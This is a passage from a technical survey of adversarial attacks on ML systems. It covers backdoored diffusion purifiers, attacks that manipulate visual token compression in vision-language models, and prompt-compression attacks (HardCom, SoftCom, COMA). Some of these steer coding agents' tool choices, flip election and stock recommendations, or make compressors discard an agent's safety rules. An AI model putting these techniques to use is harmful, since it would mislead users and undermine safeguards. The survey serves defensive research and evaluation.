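Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that this gave inaccurate gradients. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they calculated gradients through a shortened version of the process and tested the resulting images on the full one. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients instead. Their software saves the image after each denoising step, then works backwards, recalculating one step at a time.

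The table gives the accuracy of a classifier protected by DiffPure on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Test | Gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues, one cleaning per image | Exact | 45.7% |
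| Du and colleagues, 50 cleanings per image | Exact | 42.8% |

Du and colleagues averaged over 50 cleanings because the noise is random, so a single run can favor the attack or the defense by chance. A test that stops as soon as the defense fails on one random run exaggerates how effective the attack is.

Other purifiers lost more accuracy under attack. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.6 to 24.1 percent. In tests by Du and colleagues, a purifier based on an older kind of generative model was only 6.1 percent accurate.

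DiffPure's accuracy under attack now looks fairly stable. Three groups using different methods measured it at between 42 and 49 percent, whereas the accuracy of the simple filters of 2018 fell to zero. But DiffPure does only about as well as adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues measured at 47 percent in 2018, and it also has to run a large generative model on every image.

The limit of 8 levels per pixel also affects how well purifiers do in tests. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, cite a 2025 attack, DiffBreak, that makes broad, smooth changes guided by what people notice, and report that such changes can make standard diffusion purification collapse. Their own purifier, TARO, repeatedly adjusts the image towards a blend of versions cleaned at different noise levels, and it did better than earlier purifiers in their tests. They also warn that such a purifier can look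 far more robust than it is if the attack's gradient skips the adjustment loop.

Evaluation remains uneven in 2026. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and that repeated gradient steps with EOT work better. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's test of DiffPure, switching between these two attacks changed the result by almost 17 percentage points.

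Researchers have also extended purifiers from small photographs to the web pages that AI agents read. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested several on pages from a web shop. When the attack was adapted to the purifier, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 percent with JPEG and from 39.6 to 12.1 percent with simple added noise. These figures come from only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be chance. The paper also found that the robustness of diffusion purifiers came from the overall amount of noise, and that tailoring the noise to each page did not improve it.

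### A purifier with a backdoor

All these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the purifier. Training a diffusion model can take weeks on expensive hardware, so many operators will download one. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the downloaded model contains a backdoor.

In the main scenario, the attacker publishes a compromised diffusion model that works as advertised. The operator downloads it, tests it and puts it in front of a classifier that the attacker has never seen. The attacker then submits images with a trigger. The attack fails if the operator doesn't install the compromised model.

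To build the backdoor, the attacker first finds a single pattern r that makes a substitute classifier give wrong answers. A trigger image is a faint mixture of a picture and this pattern:

xᵣ = (1 − α) · x + α · r

The attacker mixes the trigger pattern into an image with a weight α of around 0.06. An unmodified purifier removes most of the pattern, so the attacker continues training the diffusion model on both ordinary and trigger images, and the model learns to restore the pattern along with the rest of the image.

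With an honest purifier on CIFAR-10, the classifier misread 11.6 percent of the trigger images. With the compromised one it misread 81.7 percent. Accuracy on clean images barely moved, from 89.2 to 89.0 percent, and accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples fell only from 86.3 to 84.5 percent. An operator who ran the usual tests would have approved the model. (The last two figures are about twice what adaptive attacks leave, so the adversarial examples were probably not adapted to the purifier.)

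The attack worked better the more closely the attacker's substitute models resembled the real classifier. Against a vision transformer, the error rate was 35.4 percent when the substitutes were all other types of network and 57.3 percent when they included a vision transformer.

Li and colleagues also attacked certified robustness, which is meant to give a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to an image thousands of times, cleans each copy with the diffusion model and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

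R = (σ / 2) · (G⁻¹(p₁) − G⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise and G is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the share of trigger images that the system classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 fell from 59.8 percent with an uncompromised diffusion model to 8.7 percent with the compromised one. For clean images, it fell only from 61.4 to 59.8 percent. The guarantee is still mathematically valid, but it applies to the whole system, including the compromised denoiser.

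In a second scenario, the operator starts with an untampered diffusion model and fine-tunes it on images collected from the internet, some of which the attacker has planted. The classifier misclassified 41.5 percent of trigger images when 0.3 percent of the fine-tuning images carried the trigger, and 79.1 percent when 2 percent did.

Li and colleagues tried several countermeasures against the compromised download:

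- Limiting how far the purifier may change each pixel to 8 levels left the attack at 85.6 percent. It also ruined the purifier's normal work, cutting accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples to 33.4 percent.
- Adversarial training of the classifier reduced the attack to 22.2 percent on one standard network, at some cost in clean accuracy. An attacker who prepared for this, partly by using a stronger trigger, got back to 49.5 percent.
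- Elijah, an existing detector for backdoored diffusion models, looks for triggers in the random noise from which a model generates pictures. The researchers argue that it would miss this backdoor, whose trigger sits in the input image.

They also proposed a detector. It adds noise to clean images until almost nothing of them remains, has the diffusion model rebuild them, and checks how the classifier labels the results. An uncompromised model produces varied images with varied labels, while a compromised one tends to rebuild the trigger, so the labels cluster. In a trial with ten uncompromised and ten compromised models, the detector worked well when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, the results for the two groups overlapped. The detector also misses triggers that don't fool a classifier by themselves, although in the experiments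 backdoors of that kind lowered accuracy on clean images by almost nine points, which an operator could notice.

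## Attacks on visual token compression

Visual token compression saves computation by dropping or merging some of the tokens into which a vision-language model has divided an image. Learned codecs and purifiers act earlier, producing a new image as the model's input. An attacker can exploit token compression by changing which tokens are kept.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in most of the experiments below, divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes its content. An alignment module then converts these lists into tokens that the language model can process alongside the user's question (*EvoComp*, 2026).

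The language model compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that visual tokens make up about 80 percent of the input in common tasks, and that a 128-frame video can need more than 18,000 of them. At that 80 percent share, keeping one visual token in five reduces the input to 36 percent of its original length and the number of comparisons to about 13 percent.

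*A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy* (2025) sorts compression methods into four groups. Some pool neighbouring tokens, some merge or drop similar tokens, some rank tokens by the attention they receive, and some use the user's question to decide which tokens to keep. The attacks in this section target the attention ranking.

### Ten tokens, four kept

Attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other token. Many compressors use them as a measure of importance:

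sⱼ = (1 / |R|) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention from word token i to visual token j, and R is the set of word tokens whose attention the compressor uses. FastV, a widely studied method, uses only the last word token, at the second layer of the language model, and keeps the visual tokens with the highest scores. PDrop repeats this at several depths, while SparseVLM uses several word tokens and merges some of the low-scoring visual tokens. VisionZip ranks visual tokens earlier, in the vision encoder, without using the question.

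Suppose a driving assistant has to say whether the car may go ahead. The image has ten tokens, and the compressor keeps four.

| What the token shows | Original score | Score after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Car in front | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Red light | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Lane marking | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Wall, tree, sky, cloud, kerb | 0.08 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.04 |

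The red light originally ranks fourth and survives, but after the change the lane marking takes its place. A model that keeps all ten tokens still gives the red light almost as much attention as before, so its answer probably stays the same. A model that keeps only four discards the red light. As with JPEG rounding, a tiny change has a large effect if it crosses a threshold. The text tokens may already have absorbed a little information about the light in the first layers, but later layers can't attend to it again.

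Zhang and colleagues use a similar driving scene to illustrate the danger. They did not test a vehicle.

### Making unimportant tokens rank highest

Even random noise makes a compressed model less reliable. Zhang and colleagues added noise of up to 16 or 32 brightness levels per pixel and found that accuracy fell further when the compressor kept fewer tokens. When they forced the compressor to keep the same tokens for a noisy image as for the clean version, accuracy returned almost to its clean level. The noise had therefore reduced accuracy mainly by changing how the compressor ranked the tokens, while their content remained largely usable.

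Their Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) changes the ranking deliberately. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the compression settings. CAA alters only the patches with the lowest scores, so a model that uses all tokens can still find the evidence it needs. It looks for alterations that minimise

L = −α Σ log σ(s(ℓ) − s(m)) − β Σ log σ(s(b) − s(a))

In the first sum, ℓ is a token that originally ranked low and m is one that ranked high. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the sum shrinks as ℓ overtakes m. The second sum reverses the order within the low-ranked group, where b was originally less important than a. This puts the least informative tokens at the top. CAA also distorts the content of the promoted tokens, in case they still hold useful information.

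The attack has to compare tokens, because compression keeps a token only if it ranks above others. When the researchers maximised the scores of the low-ranked tokens without this comparison, the average loss of accuracy under compression fell from 67 to 17 percent.

Tests of CAA covered LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL on three benchmarks, with FastV, PDrop and SparseVLM as the compressors. When compression kept 20 percent of the tokens, the models lost an average of 56.6 percent of their accuracy under attack. Without compression, they lost 8.0 percent on the same attacked images.

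The table shows percent accuracy with FastV on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On clean images with all tokens, LLaVA scored 97.8 percent and Qwen2.5-VL scored 95.5 percent.

| Tokens kept | LLaVA: clean, compressed | LLaVA: attacked, all tokens | LLaVA: attacked, compressed | Qwen: clean, compressed | Qwen: attacked, all tokens | Qwen: attacked, compressed |
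|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2 | 90.0 | 60.5 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 37.9 |
| 40% | 94.0 | 91.0 | 56.2 | 91.7 | 85.8 | 29.4 |
| 30% | 91.6 | 92.3 | 47.6 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 22.2 |
| 20% | 88.4 | 92.0 | 36.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 74.0 | 96.5 | 15.9 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 10.8 |

Stronger compression generally makes the attack more damaging, and harder to notice when the model runs on all tokens. This is probably because the attacker needs to alter only about as many patches as the compressor will keep.

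Some of these scores are far below the 50 percent that guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered differently with and without the image. On a yes-or-no question, a model that loses the image therefore tends to give the wrong answer. A score of 6.1 percent means that Qwen answered almost as if it had no image. The same attack would reduce accuracy less on an ordinary set of questions, some of which a model can answer without the image.

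The attacker could also change each pixel in the chosen patches by up to 32 levels, four times the limit in the previous section's purifier tests. Zhang and colleagues consider these changes largely imperceptible because they cover only part of the image.

A second version of the attack doesn't require the target's weights or exact settings. The attacker uses a different model to prepare a border around the picture, so that the target's compressor keeps the border and drops the picture. With LLaVA as the substitute and Qwen2.5-VL as the target, Qwen lost 53.4 percent of its accuracy on POPE when it kept 20 percent of its tokens at the second layer, and about 14 percent without compression.

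The border takes up about 30 percent of the patches, and the attacker may set its pixels to any value. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a natural margin, but a person looking at the image would probably notice it. They also found that this version did much better than two standard black-box attacks, including HopSkipJump, but they gave those attacks only 600 queries each, and such attacks often need thousands.

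### Attackers who know only the vision encoder

Many vision-language models reuse a public vision encoder, so an attacker may have its weights even if the rest of the system is secret. *VEAttack* exploits this by disrupting the encoder's output, without considering compression.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, argue that attacks of this kind make compressed models look more robust than they are, because the attacks direct effort at tokens that the compressor will discard. Their attack, CAGE, concentrates on tokens likely to survive and doesn't require knowledge of the compressor or how many tokens it keeps. They designed CAGE to make the model fail, without requiring that the model still answer correctly when all tokens are available.

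Two attacks from September 2026 do try to preserve the model's correct answers when it uses all visual tokens. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a compression-specific failure by comparing four answers to the same question. The model must answer correctly for the clean image with and without compression and for the attacked image with all tokens, but incorrectly for the attacked image after compression.

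Their attack, CIRA, uses the encoder's attention as a stand-in for whatever ranking the unknown compressor uses. It maximises

corr(s′, u) − λ Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

The first term is the correlation between the new scores s′ and the reversed original ranking u. The second term limits damage to the tokens that the attack pushes out, so that a model given all the tokens can still read them. In this term, dᵢ measures how much the content of token i has changed, and wᵢ depends on how many of the possible token budgets would exclude that token. For example, if the system may keep anywhere from 32 to 192 tokens, a token that falls from rank 20 to rank 100 is excluded at every budget from 32 to 99, or 68 of the 161 possible budgets.

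Li and colleagues altered each image once, by at most 4 levels per pixel, and tested the same altered image against four compressors at four token budgets. On LLaVA-1.5, compression-specific failures occurred on an average of 20.4 percent of eligible images. The share rose from 12.0 percent with 192 tokens to 28.8 percent with 32. With all 576 tokens, the attack caused errors on 6.9 percent of the images that LLaVA had answered correctly.

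The attack needed both its ranking term and its protection for displaced tokens. In tests with VisionZip, removing the ranking term cut compression-specific failures from 18.2 to 3.7 percent. Removing the protection instead left these failures near 18.2 percent but raised errors when all tokens were kept from 6.9 to 23.1 percent.

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FATA, an attack that has the same goal and needs the same access. FATA picks the 64 tokens that receive the most attention in the clean image and lowers the attention they receive while keeping their content close to the original. The changes to the image are even smaller, at most 2 levels per pixel.

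LLaVA-1.5 kept 96.3 percent of its accuracy under FATA when it used all 576 visual tokens. Compression led to wrong answers on 22.1 percent of the attacked images that the model answered correctly with all tokens and whose clean versions it answered correctly with compression. The accuracy gap between clean and attacked images grew from 3.5 points with all tokens to 9.3 points with 64 and 15.6 points with 16.

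Both September papers also ran CAGE and CAA in their own setups. All figures below are percentages for LLaVA-1.5.

| Attack | Li and colleagues: errors with all tokens | Li and colleagues: compression-specific failures | Yan and colleagues: accuracy kept with all tokens | Yan and colleagues: failures only under compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 46.0 | 5.5 | not tested | not tested |
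| CAGE | 50.2 | 5.9 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| CAA | 3.3 | 3.2 | 89.8 | 15.7 |
| CIRA | 6.9 | 20.4 | not tested | not tested |
| FATA | not tested | not tested | 96.3 | 22.1 |

CAGE's two results look contradictory mainly because the papers use different denominators for the failure rate. Li and colleagues use all images that the model answered correctly before the attack. Yan and colleagues use only images that the model still answers correctly after the attack when it keeps all tokens, and few images meet that condition under CAGE. By Yan and colleagues' measure, CIRA's rate would be roughly 22 percent, about the same as FATA's. No test has compared CIRA and FATA directly.

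CAA did much worse in both papers than in the paper that introduced it. The most likely reason is their smaller limit on pixel changes, 4 or 2 levels instead of 32. CAA changes only unimportant patches, so it probably needs larger pixel changes. Li and colleagues also drew their questions at random, while Yan and colleagues used only questions that LLaVA got wrong when the picture was black, which probably contributed to CAA's better result in their test.

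Yan and colleagues' setup also differs from normal compression because they filled all 576 positions with copies of the tokens that remained after dropping or merging. This makes the two conditions easier to compare, but a real system wouldn't do it because it would lose the saving in computation. Their figures may therefore not carry over exactly to a deployed compressor.

All three selective attacks generally did more damage as the model kept fewer tokens, with small exceptions. Qwen, for example, did slightly better under CAA with 10 percent of its tokens than with 20 percent. Even when LLaVA kept half its tokens, CAA reduced its score on POPE to 60.5 percent. The choice of tokens also matters, even when their number stays fixed. Li and colleagues took images that had failed under compression and exchanged 7.5 percent of the individually kept tokens for discarded ones. A random exchange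 corrected 17.4 percent of the failures, while a guided exchange of the same size corrected 42.0 percent. The guided exchange used the correct answer to choose tokens, so no operator could use it as a repair.

### Why a test with all tokens misses these failures

A developer might test a model with all its tokens and turn compression on later, when the service needs to run faster. Such a test would have missed the attack in the CAA experiment with 10 percent of tokens kept, where LLaVA answered correctly on 96.5 percent of the attacked images without compression and 15.9 percent with it. Testing the compressed model only on clean images would also have missed the attack, since it scored 74.0 percent on them.

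Standard attack images, which are made without considering compression, can be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues used them against Qwen2.5-VL, the model scored 20.5 percent on the MME benchmark with all tokens and 32.7 percent with FastV compression. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that compression made the model safer.

These failures are also hard to investigate. Some systems keep fewer tokens when they are busy, so an image that causes an error at peak time may get a correct answer when an engineer retests it under lighter load. To find them, a developer has to run each attacked image with all its tokens and at every compression level the service uses.

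An attack can be harmful without being selective. At the compression levels Yan and colleagues considered practical, LLaVA gave wrong answers to 75.6 percent of questions under CAGE and 30.4 percent under FATA, although a full-token test is more likely to detect CAGE.

All these experiments used open models. The CAA paper cites releases of DeepSeek-V3.2 as evidence that deployed systems use this kind of compression, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is a text model. It is unclear how many commercial vision services drop tokens this way.

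### Stabilising the choice of tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that removes the image regions LLaVA ranks highest, on the theory that an attack has raised their ranking. This raised the compressed model's accuracy on attacked images from 33.7 to 66.9 percent but lowered it on clean images from 84.1 to 65.5 percent, because the highest-ranked regions normally contain the answer. Removing low-ranked or random regions left accuracy under attack at about 40 percent or less.

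Li and colleagues had more success with a defence that compares token rankings across four copies of the image, three of them shifted by 7 pixels sideways, downwards or both. It keeps the tokens with the best average rank. Important parts of a clean picture tend to rank highly in every copy, while tokens promoted by CIRA often rank highly in only some. With VisionZip, the defence cut CIRA's compression-specific failures from 18.2 to 3.4 percent. Processing the extra copies offsets some of the computation saved by compression.

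An adaptive attacker who optimised the image across all four shifts raised the failure rate back to 12.7 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the same attack without the defence. Averaging the rankings therefore offers some protection against an attacker who knows about it, but about three-quarters of the attack's effect remains.

### Pruning as a defence

Dropping tokens can also remove harmful content. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They suggest that safety training on text works less well when an image is present because some visual tokens don't fit the patterns the language model learned from words. If so, removing these tokens should restore some refusals.

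The method drops the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the words in the second half of the prompt. It does this in the middle layers, where it worked best. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL refused harmful requests in three sets of jailbreaks.

| Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 19.0% | 8.5% | 33.7% | 20.4% |
| FastV | 0.0% | 29.8% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
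| PDrop | 4.5% | 20.2% | 38.6% | 21.1% |
| Robustness-oriented pruning | 31.5% | 30.0% | 39.5% | 33.7% |

Ordinary pruning had mixed effects. FastV eliminated refusals on SafeBench but more than tripled them on HADES. Gu and colleagues' method improved all three results, although the model still failed to refuse about two-thirds of the requests. Adding the method to AdaShield, an existing prompt-based defence, raised AdaShield's refusal rate from 72.0 to 93.8 percent. Dropping the tokens that received the most attention severely weakened the model's safety.

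For the main results, the researchers searched for the best layer and pruning rate on separate validation examples. They describe this as an estimate of the upper limit, but also report strong gains with one fixed choice of layers.

These results don't contradict the attacks above. The jailbreak images come from existing benchmarks, so their makers did not design them around this pruning method. The benchmarks also measure refusals, while CAA, CIRA and FATA make a model give wrong answers to harmless questions.

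Wang and others presented a method called Safety-Aware Pruning at ICML 2026. Li and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the vulnerabilities that pruning itself introduces. They discuss it only briefly, without giving results or mentioning any test against an adaptive attacker.

An adaptive attacker might well defeat robustness-oriented pruning, because the method keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the words, and CAA manipulates a very similar score. The method prunes in later layers than FastV, but this may not help much. When Zhang and colleagues aimed CAA at LLaVA's eighth layer and the compressor dropped tokens at the second layer, the attack kept more than half of its effect.

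## Attacks on prompt compression

Prompt compression shortens text before a language model processes it, much as visual token compression reduces the number of tokens that represent an image. An agent may fetch and compress text from any web page, product description or software manual, so an attacker only has to write one of these to get text into the compressor.

Hard compression deletes tokens and leaves ordinary text with gaps. Soft compression replaces the text with a few vectors (lists of numbers) that the model takes as input. Most compressors of either kind are designed only to save tokens, but *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to defend models against jailbreaks.

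### Scoring words by how predictable they are

Selective Context and LLMLingua, two widely used hard compressors, run a small language model over the text to estimate how predictable each token is from the words before it. A token with probability p gets the score

s = −log₂ p

After "the President of the United", the word "States" is almost certain, so its score is close to zero. Deleting it loses little information because the reader can fill it in. A price or a surname is much harder to guess, so it gets a high score. The compressor deletes low-scoring tokens until the text fits its token budget. Researchers often use perplexity instead, which is 1/p for a single token with probability p and produces the same ranking.

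Deleting predictable words can make a prompt up to 20 times shorter, and because the result is still text, any language model can read it. But predictability is only a rough guide to importance. Deleting a common word like "not", for example, may reverse a sentence's meaning.

The in-context autoencoder (ICAE) is a soft compressor. Its trained encoder turns a long passage into a small set of vectors, which the language model uses to answer questions. AutoCompressors, another soft method, has the language model produce the vectors itself. Soft methods reach compression ratios between 4 and 480, but a developer can't read the vectors to check which facts were kept.

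### How two stray letters remove a price

*CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on a passage about Super Bowl 50, which says that the broadcaster CBS charged an average of $5 million for a 30-second commercial. Compression reduces this to fragments, but "$5 million" survives, so the model can answer a question about the cost.

The attacker then changes "$5 million" to "$x5c million". A person would probably dismiss this as a typo. The compressor now keeps the 5 but deletes the dollar sign and the word "million", and the model replies that the text doesn't give the price.

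The edit has this effect because the software splits "$x5c" into different tokens from "$5", and each later token's score depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the compressor keeps tokens that score at least 4. If the small model originally gives "million" a probability of 1/32, the word scores 5 and the compressor keeps it. If the edit happens to raise that probability to 1/8, the score falls to 3 and the compressor drops the word.

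Most spelling mistakes make text harder to predict, which should help a word survive. An attacker who wants to delete a fact therefore has to search for the right mistake. The attack on hard compressors, HardCom, tries many variants of a word and measures each one's perplexity with a public model such as GPT-2. It stops when the word w crosses the compressor's cutoff:

to delete w: PPL(w) < PPL⁽ᵏ⁾

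to keep w: PPL(w) > PPL⁽ᵏ⁾ + γ

Here PPL⁽ᵏ⁾ is the perplexity of the token at the cutoff, and γ is a safety margin. The edits include typos, look-alike letters and extra spaces inside words. HardCom can also swap in synonyms, add punctuation or put a word such as "notably" before the target. For product descriptions, it can change the adjectives and adverbs around a selling point. It rejects variants that score too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

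The attacker doesn't need access to the language model that reads the compressed text (the backend model). The compressor is easier to imitate because it often relies on a small model that anyone can download.

### What the November 2025 versions measured

Liu and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2025 and had revised it twice by 17 November. The 7 November version gives the most detailed results for HardCom, with Llama-3.1-8B as the backend model.

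In the question-answering test, the attacker edited a Wikipedia passage and succeeded if the model's answer changed, whatever the new answer was. In the preference test, the model chose among five descriptions of products or software tools, and the attacker edited one, either to promote it or to demote the model's top choice. The table shows how often the answer or the choice changed.

| Text before compression | Answers, Selective Context | Answers, LLMLingua | Choices, Selective Context | Choices, LLMLingua |
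|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 16% | 13% | 24% | 19% |
| Random typing errors | 19% | 15% | 36% | 31% |
| Best prompt injection tested | 24% | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| HardCom, word edits | 80% | 62% | 70% promoted, 98% demoted | 69% promoted, 96% demoted |

The first row presumably shows the loss from compression without an attacker. Random errors in the target words changed few additional answers, so HardCom's success in that test seems to come mainly from its search for edits that cross the cutoff.

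The prompt injections were weak baselines. One only appended a sentence such as "I am the best, please select me", which would be barely relevant to a question about the price of a commercial.

The version of 17 November reports averages across compressors and types of edit. HardCom succeeded 82 percent of the time on product recommendation and 68 percent on question answering. SoftCom, the attack on soft compressors, succeeded 65 percent of the time on product recommendation and 87 percent on question answering. The abstract gives only the higher figure for each task, so its 82 percent is for HardCom and its 87 percent is for SoftCom.

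HardCom's 82 percent also combines unequal results for demotion and promotion. In the detailed figures from 7 November, which give the same overall average, demotion worked about 96 percent of the time and promotion about 68 percent. Demotion is probably easier because the favourite only has to lose a selling point, while a promoted product has to beat four others.

In question answering, HardCom's success rate varied widely with the backend model. With word edits and Selective Context, it changed 80 percent of answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 49 percent from Qwen3-14B and 41 percent from Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' greater size and ability. Size can't be the whole explanation, because HardCom changed 78 percent of answers from Llama-3-70B, the largest model tested. Demotion worked at least 85 percent of the time on all six models.

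The paper also describes the edits as highly stealthy, with a similarity of 0.98 to the original. That figure fits the question-answering passages, where the attacker changes a few characters in a long text. When HardCom promoted a product by changing words, the similarity in meaning was only 0.52 out of 1. Requiring edits to stay closer to the original lowered the attack's success rate on question answering from 83 percent with no limit to 62 percent with a strict one.

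### Moving the vectors of a soft compressor

A soft compressor has no cutoff for a word to cross. SoftCom instead changes the input so that the compressed vectors h resemble those of another text, or differ as much as possible from the original's:

targeted: minimise −cos(h, h_target)

untargeted: minimise cos(h, h_original)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. SoftCom can add a suffix to the passage or change the representation of tokens already in it. Other terms in the calculation penalise large changes to keep the result close to normal language. The search ran for at most 100 rounds on a single graphics card.

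In one test on AutoCompressors, the full method changed 94.3 percent of answers. Dropping the penalties raised that share to 98.6 percent, but perplexity rose from 21.7 to 58.4, so the text became much less natural.

SoftCom is harder to use in practice than one would expect from these numbers. It calculates gradients through the compressor, so the attacker needs the compressor's weights. It also optimises vectors or mixtures of tokens. An attacker would have to convert these into text to put them on a public web page, and the conversion could weaken the attack.

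### Demonstrations in Cursor, Cline and Ollama

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack in two working agents, the coding assistants Cursor and Cline, both using OpenAI's GPT-5 with LLMLingua as the compressor. The user asked for code to detect pedestrians in an image, and the assistant had to choose a suitable tool from a long list of descriptions. Five small edits to one description made the assistant switch from a Google vision model to one from Facebook.

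Cursor is closed-source, so the researchers connected their own compressor to it. The demonstration doesn't show that Cursor was vulnerable as sold. Cline is open source, and they added compression to it through LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents.

The other demonstrations used Ollama, a program for running models locally, with DeepSeek-R1 as the backend model. The user supplied profiles of five candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and asked which was best. After six edits to Kamala Harris's profile, the recommendation changed from Harris to Donald Trump. In a similar test with five stocks, edits to the description of Nvidia changed the recommendation from Apple to Nvidia.

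These are single examples chosen to show a success, so they can't be used to estimate how often such an attempt would work. The system prompt for the election and stock questions also included an instruction to ignore all prior knowledge of the subject, which made the supplied text unusually influential.

A careful reader would notice some of the edits, such as "hardware" changed to "madware" and "strengthening" changed to "sttenging". But a user who lets an agent collect the text may never look at it.

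### Why existing detectors miss the edits

Most detectors found fewer than 10 percent of the altered texts, and the best result was 17 percent. Liu and colleagues tried three approaches.

One detector measured perplexity, since tampering often makes text less natural. It detected none of the product descriptions that HardCom had edited to demote a product. This is probably because HardCom demotes a product by making its key words more predictable, while the detector flags text that is less predictable than normal. A version that examined short stretches of text separately also detected none.

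Another approach used StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to resist prompt injection. Both target misplaced commands, and a misspelled product feature isn't one. In the third approach, GPT-5 judged whether the text seemed natural and coherent. It flagged 17 percent of the descriptions that HardCom had promoted with word edits, but mostly under 10 percent of the others.

All three approaches were designed to detect tampering. The tests did not include repairing the text before compression, for instance by correcting spelling and removing odd characters. That would be a natural defence against the typing errors, though not against synonyms or added adjectives.

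### When rules and web pages compete for space

A later version of the paper, retitled *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes a more serious risk that arises when developers compress trusted text, such as the agent's safety rules, together with untrusted text, such as a web page, under one length limit. An attacker who controls only the page can then make the compressor discard some of the rules.

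Suppose the rules take up 100 tokens and the page 300, and the compressor keeps the 200 highest-scoring tokens of the combined text. With an ordinary page, it might keep 60 tokens of the rules and 140 of the page. If the attacker's edits push 40 more of the page's tokens above the cutoff, only 20 tokens of the rules remain. The attacker can do this without changing the rules, and perhaps without knowing what they are.

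Unlike prompt injection, an attack on the compressor needs no meaningful instruction, and the altered text doesn't have to survive compression. In the Super Bowl example, the compressor removes the stray letters x and c before the model reads the passage. A filter placed after the compressor would receive a short, harmless text with a price missing.

Compression loses information even when nobody interferes, so a fair measure of the attack has to leave that ordinary loss out. Liu and colleagues call the remainder adversarial information loss. It is the extra damage to the final result that comes from steering the compressor:

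extra damage = damage after steered compression − damage after ordinary compression

The November figures give a rough illustration. With Selective Context, HardCom changed 80 percent of answers, compared with 16 percent for unaltered text, a difference of 64 points. With LLMLingua, the difference was 49 points.

This subtraction still includes any harm the edits would do without a compressor. An extra adjective may persuade a model that reads the full description, and a garbled number may confuse it. The four-answer test applied to CIRA, the attack on visual tokens in the previous section, would separate this harm from any caused by compression, because it also checks the altered input without compression.

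In the new attack, COMA, the attacker prepares edits using their own substitute compressors and backend models, then uses the edits against a target they can't inspect. Across three tasks and six compressors, COMA succeeded 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 21 percent for the best alternative. It also worked in two case studies with real agents. COMA's average is lower than HardCom's from November, but the two averages cover different tests, so the difference doesn't show that COMA is weaker.

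The simplest protection against competition for space is to compress the rules and the page separately, each with its own budget, or to leave the rules uncompressed. The attacker's text then cannot take space from the rules. Compression can still drop facts from the page itself, so this would not have preserved the price of the Super Bowl commercial.

### Invisible characters that protect a web page

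Publishers could use the same weakness against companies that copy their work. Websites can ask crawlers to stay away, or block the ones they recognise, but an agent that browses like a person can often get past both. *Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) proposes a tool called CAPE, which adds invisible characters to a page to disrupt an agent's compressor without changing the visible text.

CAPE mainly concerns compressors that work by rewriting. A language model reads the page and produces a shorter version, so the aim is to make that model write badly. CAPE first searches for invisible sequences on an open model whose weights the publisher has. It looks for a sequence that maximises

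(1/T) Σₜ [H(qₜ) + λₐ log qₜ(A) − λₗ log qₜ(W)]

Here qₜ is the model's next-token probability distribution at position t, and T is the number of positions. H is high when the model's predictions are uncertain. A is a set of odd tokens, such as rare symbols, and W is a set of tokens common in ordinary prose. The best sequences therefore make the compressor's predictions uncertain and make it more likely to produce noise and less likely to produce normal sentences.

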